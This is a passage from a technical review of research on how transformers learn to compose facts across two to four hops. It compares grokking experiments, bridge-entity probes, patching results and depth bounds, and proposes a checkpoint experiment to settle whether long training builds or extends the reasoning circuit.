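He and colleagues studied transformers whose layers share weights, with φ at 18.0. On out-of-distribution chains, the bridge entity became readable long before the answers stabilized, but they report that in-distribution chains had followed the path through the bridge entity since early in training. They therefore describe grokking as the gradual integration of memorized facts into an existing path rather than the discovery of a new way to reason.

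The researchers also trained models on extra chains that included OOD facts, which are normally absent from the training chains. For example, (Ana, teacher, Bo) and (Bo, neighbour, Cy) might both be OOD facts, while Bo's employer and Dia's coach are ID facts. The test chain, "Ana, teacher, neighbour", is never in the training data.

| Extra practice for OOD facts | Example of an added chain | Result on OOD chains |
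|---|---|---|
| none | none | bridge readable by about 300,000 steps, answers stable after a million |
| as first hops and as second hops | "Ana, teacher, employer" and "Dia, coach, neighbour" | within 300,000 steps, every correct answer comes with a readable bridge |
| as second hops only | "Dia, coach, neighbour" | accuracy rises late, but the middle layers show no correct bridge |

He and colleagues consider the fully supplemented model functionally equivalent to the one trained much longer. They conclude that training can stop once a model given enough chains has fitted its training data, and that long training is worthwhile mainly when such chains are scarce.

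This is useful advice, but the run is weak evidence about the order in which the original model learned. The added chains use both facts in the roles that the test requires, so the test chain now closely resembles an unseen ID chain. With φ at 18.0, models learn unseen ID chains with almost no delay, and quick success would be expected under either account. The supplemented model was also trained separately on different data, so it may have reached the same solution by a different route.

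He and colleagues call the run with extra second hops only "fake grokked". The test chain now needs an OOD fact only in the first hop, and ordinary models also learn to answer such chains late. The run's late success is therefore not surprising in itself, but the missing bridge is odd.

In a random graph, only the two facts about Ana's teacher and Bo's neighbour connect Ana's question to Cy. A model that answers such questions reliably must therefore either use Bo's identity, perhaps in a form the lens can't read, or have learned a direct association between Ana and Cy, as in the one-layer models of Lin and colleagues. He and colleagues say they could not explore many kinds of added data because each run took so long, so it is unclear when models end up in this state.

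### New facts in a finished model

The 2,000 new facts that He and colleagues taught their finished models each gave an entity a relation it had not had before. The fine-tuning data also included 8,000 of the original ID facts, to prevent forgetting, and every chain built entirely from those 8,000, so no chain used a new fact. If the researchers drew the 8,000 at random, there were about 32,000 of these chains.

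The models with the circuit could soon use a new fact as a first hop but not as a second hop. For example, if the new fact was that Bo's landlord is Max, they could name the neighbour of Bo's landlord but not the landlord of Ana's teacher, who is Bo.

The success in the first hop fits the idea that an existing path takes in new facts. The failure in the second hop is more surprising, because the layers share their weights and the model could already state who Bo's landlord was. The model handled the new facts as it had handled the OOD facts at about 300,000 steps, when it recovered the bridge but could not yet use it reliably.

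According to He and colleagues, the new facts would need either another long phase of grokking or many more examples, including chains that use them. So the first million steps seem to have made particular facts usable as second hops without teaching the model to use facts it learned later the same way. The fully supplemented model did just as well with the new facts as the one trained much longer, so the extra training added no flexibility on this test. The "fake grokked" model could not use the new facts in either hop.

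### Where the accounts part

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences between the experiments.

| | Wang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | each has its own weights | shared weights |
| φ in the internal measurements | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| What the model learns late | unseen ID chains | OOD chains |
| Evidence for the path | logit lens and causal tracing | logit lens |

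The two groups also use "grokked" to mean different things. He and colleagues call a model non-grokked if it still fails on OOD chains, but with φ at 18.0, such a model has very probably already learned the unseen ID chains. Comparing grokked and non-grokked models on ID chains then means comparing two models that have both learned to compose ID facts, and both accounts predict that these models follow the same path.

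*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) also defines grokking by OOD chains, as the first training step at which accuracy on them exceeds 10%. Models that ran the same layers repeatedly or read from one shared memory at several depths crossed this threshold, but ordinary models did not. An ordinary model trained on the original kind of data therefore has no counterpart to the long final stage that He and colleagues describe, in which OOD facts become usable as second hops.

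How early the path appears probably depends more on φ than on the shared layers. Kohli and colleagues also trained a model with shared layers, but with φ at 7.2, so each fact appeared in fewer chains. At first, the model answered training chains without a reliably readable bridge. The bridge became readable when the model began to answer unseen ID chains, and success on OOD chains came last. These are also lens readings, so the lens may have missed a bridge in the early model. Still, they suggest that at this lower φ, a phase of stored answers precedes the path in this architecture too.

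In ordinary models, long training seems to first build the circuit and then extend it. Ye and colleagues could not transfer a bridge entity between questions while their model was memorizing, but they could once it had learned to answer unseen ID chains. Later still, the model could also use OOD facts as first hops. This last phase fits He and colleagues' description well, because the second hop already works and training connects more facts to it.

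Results from Kohli and colleagues suggest that a fact may stay out of the circuit because the model retrieves it at too late a layer. They disrupted the first two tokens of a question, restored the original state at the position of "teacher" at one depth at a time, and measured how far the answer recovered. In their ordinary model, the bridge entity of ID chains was readable by about layer 5, and restoring the state there helped. For OOD chains, the bridge became readable only from about layer 7, which leaves too few layers for a second hop. Such a fact would have to move to earlier layers to join the circuit. Depth is probably not the only obstacle, though, because Ye and colleagues could read most OOD bridges at layer 5 before their model could use them.

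### A comparison of checkpoints that would decide the matter

The remaining dispute is over how an ordinary model handles ID chains when it has just fitted its training set. The causal link from S[5, r1] to the answer, averaged over 300 chains, is weak at that point and then grows smoothly. This average would rise whether the staged route slowly became stronger for every chain or already worked for a few chains and then began to work for more and more of them.

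Existing patching results can't show whether long training builds the circuit or extends it, because a stored answer can outweigh a staged route that is already present. Ye and colleagues found that a model learns frequent second hops first, which shows that facts become usable at different times, but not whether any were usable at the start.

A better test would follow one ordinary eight-layer model, with φ at 7.2, from step 14,000 to step 700,000. At each checkpoint, the experimenters would run unseen ID chains, for which the model has no stored answer, and replace S[5, r1] with the state for a different bridge entity. For each second-hop fact, they would measure how much the probability of the newly expected answer rises, even if that answer is not the model's top prediction. Facts that never serve as second hops in training would provide a baseline.

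If long training builds the path, almost all facts should be near the baseline at step 14,000. If it extends an existing path, a minority should already show nearly the full effect, and that minority should grow with further training. A weak effect for most facts would instead suggest that the path is present for almost all of them but not yet strong enough to determine the answer.

At this point the model answers at most 9.2% of unseen chains correctly, and those chains would be especially informative to test. Experimenters could stop the last position from attending to "teacher" in layers 6 to 8 and check whether the model still answers these chains correctly. If it doesn't, its early successes already depend on information that the upper layers read from the "teacher" position. If it does, it must reach those answers in some other way, and long training would have had to build the late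 route even for these chains.

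## Settings in which the circuit has been found or has failed to form

The evidence for the staged circuit comes mostly from experiments that train an eight-layer model on chains of two facts, with one token per entity, the atomic facts included in the training data, and a loss on the answer alone. Several groups have changed one or more of these conditions, but most checked only whether the model still answers unseen chains, which it could do through a different mechanism.

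### Larger models

Wang and colleagues compared models of different sizes with φ at 5.4, 9.0 and 18.0. The larger models differed only in needing fewer training steps, but the comparison covered only accuracy. A deeper model could finish the first hop at another layer, or spread each hop over more layers, and its accuracy curve might look the same.

Ye and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5 model about 26 times the size of their usual one, and it went through the same phases. The only internal property they measured was how similar its states for the same bridge entity were. This is evidence about the first hop, but it doesn't show that the upper layers apply the second relation to those states.

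### Names of two tokens

In ordinary text, most names take several tokens, and different people share parts of their names. Wang and colleagues imitated this by giving every entity a first and a last name, with φ at 12.6. They drew the names at random from two lists of equal length and gave no two entities the same pair. With 50 names in each list, about 40 of the 2,000 entities share each first name.

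The models always learned to answer unseen ID chains, but they took longer when more entities shared a name. OOD accuracy stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the delay. The first is that a smaller vocabulary makes the model effectively smaller, but using 100 name tokens instead of 2,000 removes only about 1.5 million weights, while the layers contain 57 million. The second, that S[5, r1] now has to hold both parts of the bridge entity's name, seems more important.

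The linear probe mentioned earlier supports this. In the setting where 40 entities share each name, it decoded the second name from S[5, r1] with increasing accuracy as grokking went on.

This tells us more about the circuit than the flat curve for Bo in the one-token model does. Suppose Bo's full name is Bo Lund. To answer "Ana, teacher", the model only has to produce "Bo" at the position of "teacher", since it produces "Lund" one step later. But 40 people are called Bo, so the upper layers also need the last name to find the right neighbour. Atomic questions don't require "Lund" to be in this state, and its gradual appearance fits the formation of a second hop. However, language models often encode tokens beyond the next one, and a probe can't show that the upper layers use the information it decodes, so the internal path is only partly checked here.

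### Training without atomic facts

Ye and colleagues also trained a model only on ID chains. The training data included chains that use facts such as (Ana, teacher, Bo) and (Bo, neighbour, Cy), with their final answers, but not the facts on their own. The model still learned to answer unseen ID chains, but much later than a model that also trained on the atomic ID facts.

Ye and colleagues propose that the delay comes from the missing constraint on the form of the bridge state. This is more plausible than an explanation based on the number of facts to store, which hardly explains the delay. With φ at 7.2, the staged circuit needs about 76,000 facts with or without the atomic facts, while the memorizing solution needs 311,600 with them (4.1 times as many) and 273,600 without them (3.6 times as many).

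They measured only the accuracy of the model trained on chains alone. But a staged circuit is at least possible without atomic facts, since the clustered states in Chang and colleagues' models also formed from chains alone.

Leaving out the chains does far more harm, since Venuto and Venuto's model then failed even on ID chains. They also added Lin and colleagues' examples that map each entity to itself, but this didn't help in a graph with 20 relations per entity. This supports the view that the shortcut from Ana directly to Cy works only in simple graphs, though here too the only evidence is accuracy.

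### Chains of three and four facts

If Cy's employer is Nia, the question "Ana, teacher, neighbour, employer" has two bridge entities, Bo and Cy, and the answer Nia. Ye and colleagues trained their eight-layer model on 120,000 three-hop chains and 10,000 atomic facts, with a fifth of the facts OOD. The model learned to answer unseen chains of three ID facts. Of the seven kinds of chain with at least one OOD fact, accuracy rose substantially only for the kind in which just the first fact is OOD.

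Three separate lookups would produce this pattern, since training on an atomic fact alone would store it only in the first. But OOD facts are missing from both later hops, so the run can't show whether the second and third hops have separate stores. One could check by training some facts only as second hops and testing them as third hops.

Two bridge states became more alike in this run. The one at S[6, r2] is more informative because the training data contained no two-hop questions, so no example asked for Cy after "Ana, teacher, neighbour". The similarity at that position most likely comes from the three-hop chains. It doesn't show that the last hop uses these states. Testing that would take a patching experiment.

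Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much data models need to learn longer chains. They trained twelve-layer GPT-2 models from random weights on facts about 500 entities, arranged in five tiers of 100. Each entity has 20 relations, and each relation leads to someone in the next tier. The training data state every atomic fact and also include English questions, such as "Who is the neighbour of the teacher of Ana?", that start from an entity in the bottom tier.

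| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed for over 80% accuracy | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many training questions, accuracy dropped to 4.9% for three hops and 6.3% for four. In a smaller dataset with 10 relations per entity, the number of training questions needed rose from 4,000 to 20,000 and then 80,000 as hops were added. Yao and colleagues conclude that the need for data grows exponentially with the number of hops. The growth is clearly steep, but three chain lengths and a coarse set of training sizes can't establish its exact form. The need for data still grows more slowly than the number of possible questions, and memorized answers could not explain near-perfect accuracy after training on an eighth of those questions.

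On the smaller dataset, larger GPT-2 models, with up to 770 million weights, needed as much data as smaller ones. These comparisons, too, cover only accuracy.

Yao and colleagues blame the number of relation combinations, not the number of facts in a chain. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains. But a model could then learn the first two hops as one fixed step and combine it with the third, which would turn the task into a two-hop question. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly separate the two causes.

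A model trained first on two-hop questions, with three-hop and then four-hop ones added later, needed 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones. When the same shorter questions were mixed in from the start, the model still needed two million four-hop questions.

### Why longer chains need more layers

Yao and colleagues then varied the number of layers on the smaller dataset, using the amounts of data that had been enough for twelve-layer models, and measured accuracy on unseen questions.

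| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

To pass 90% accuracy, the model needed three layers for two hops, four layers for three hops, and five layers for four hops. These runs are preliminary, but the pattern is consistent with each further hop taking about one more layer.

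They also prove a lower bound on depth. In their questions the relations come before Ana, so the states at the relations' positions can't depend on her. Information about the relations has to reach the last few tokens through attention. The proof has four steps:

1. Assume that where each head attends doesn't depend on the entity in the question. What a head carries from the relations to a later token is then the same vector for Ana as for Dia.
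2. The proof counts four tokens from the entity onward. In a model with L layers, H heads per layer, width d and p bits per number, the vectors that reach them contain at most 4LHdp bits.
3. These bits must determine the answer for every possible entity. They must therefore distinguish all the different mappings from entities to answers that a chain of k relations can produce.
4. For some sets of relations, there are at least (3/2)^k such mappings, and distinguishing them takes more than k/2 bits.

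It follows that 4LHdp ≥ k/2, or

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Two relations are enough for step 4. All but one of the entities form a circle. The first relation moves each entity on the circle one place around it, and the second sends one of them to the entity outside the circle. Different sequences of the two relations then send different entities out of the circle. The construction requires k to be at most the number of entities minus two.

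For a fixed model size, the bound grows linearly with k, but it is far too weak to explain the table above. With a width of 768, 12 heads and 16 bits per number, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't rule out a one-layer model for four hops. It also depends on the assumption about attention and on the order of the words. In the format that Wang and colleagues use, Ana comes first, so the states at the relations can depend on her. The experiment is therefore better evidence that four hops need more layers than two.

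### Evidence that the hops follow one another

Yao and colleagues examined the internal path in one model, the twelve-layer one trained on two million four-hop questions. Using linear probes, they found all four entities along the chain only at the last token. In Wang and colleagues' format, however, Bo appears at "teacher". So where the model composes facts depends on the order of the question.

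To find out when each entity matters, they replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state from another question. The two questions had the same entity at every hop but one. For instance, both might reach Cy in the second hop, one through Bo and the other through Ivo, and then continue to the same answer. While the state still represents Bo or Ivo, the replacement should lower the probability of the right answer, because the model applies the next relation to the wrong person. Once both states represent Cy, the replacement should have little effect.

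Across 3,000 unseen questions, replacing the first entity had its strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect in deeper layers. Replacing the second entity mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and replacing later ones mattered in deeper layers. This extends the staged circuit to four hops and gives causal evidence for the order of the stages. But the tiered graph can't show whether the model stores facts twice, since each fact occurs in only one position in the chains. A single copy at the right depth might be enough to answer both the chained question and a question about the atomic fact alone.

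In this model, the effects for the first three entities all appeared around step 17,000. In the model that started with shorter questions, they appeared one after another, and later hops built on layers that already handled the earlier ones.

### Training on every token

Yao and colleagues trained their models with the ordinary next-token loss, and the models still reached 99.9% on unseen two-hop questions. So this loss doesn't prevent models from generalizing to ID chains. It also doesn't prevent a layered path from forming, since the four-hop model they examined was trained the same way.

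Zhang and Chen got a very different result with an ordinary eight-layer model of width 256 and 6.6 million weights. They used two separate graphs of 500 entities and trained on chains from only one of them. That graph supplied 10,000 chains, two for each of 5,000 ID facts. Accuracy on unseen ID chains stayed below 32% throughout training with either loss. At the end, it averaged 10% with the answer-only loss and 4% with the next-token loss.

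The model failed with both the next-token loss and the answer-only loss, so these runs don't show that the next-token loss prevents the circuit from forming. The low ratio of chains to facts, below any that Wang and colleagues tried, could explain both failures. At two chains per fact, two routes to the same entity in Zhang and Chen's graph share about 0.4 second relations on average, compared with 2.7 in the original graph at a φ of 7.2. If the data provide too little evidence for composition, we can't tell by changing the loss whether the next-token loss would be an obstacle with better data.

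An experiment could separate the two causes by raising the ratio until the answer-only model succeeds, then training the same model on the same data with the next-token loss. Zhang and Chen partly tested this by doubling the ratio to four. Final ID accuracy rose to 74% with the answer-only loss but only to 30% with the next-token loss. The loss therefore matters a good deal at this ratio, but the answer-only model had still not mastered the task, and the next-token model might only be slower. A longer run with seven or more chains per fact would be more decisive. Zhang and Chen also report only accuracy for the ordinary model, so we don't know whether the successes at the higher ratio use the staged circuit.

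Results from one of Zhang and Chen's looped models suggest how the next-token loss could interfere. The model passes its prediction after "Ana's teacher's" to a second run of the same layers. The second hop needs that prediction to be Bo, but the next-token loss trains it to be a relation, such as "neighbour". Removing this one training target raised ID accuracy from 2–4% to 99–100%, even with two chains per fact. The conflict may be less severe in an ordinary transformer, which can represent Bo without predicting his name.

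Even the order of the hops is less clear in large pretrained models. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the final answer became readable in Llama 3 8B no later than the first bridge entity in 43% of the two-hop questions where they could read both, and in 80% of the four-hop ones.
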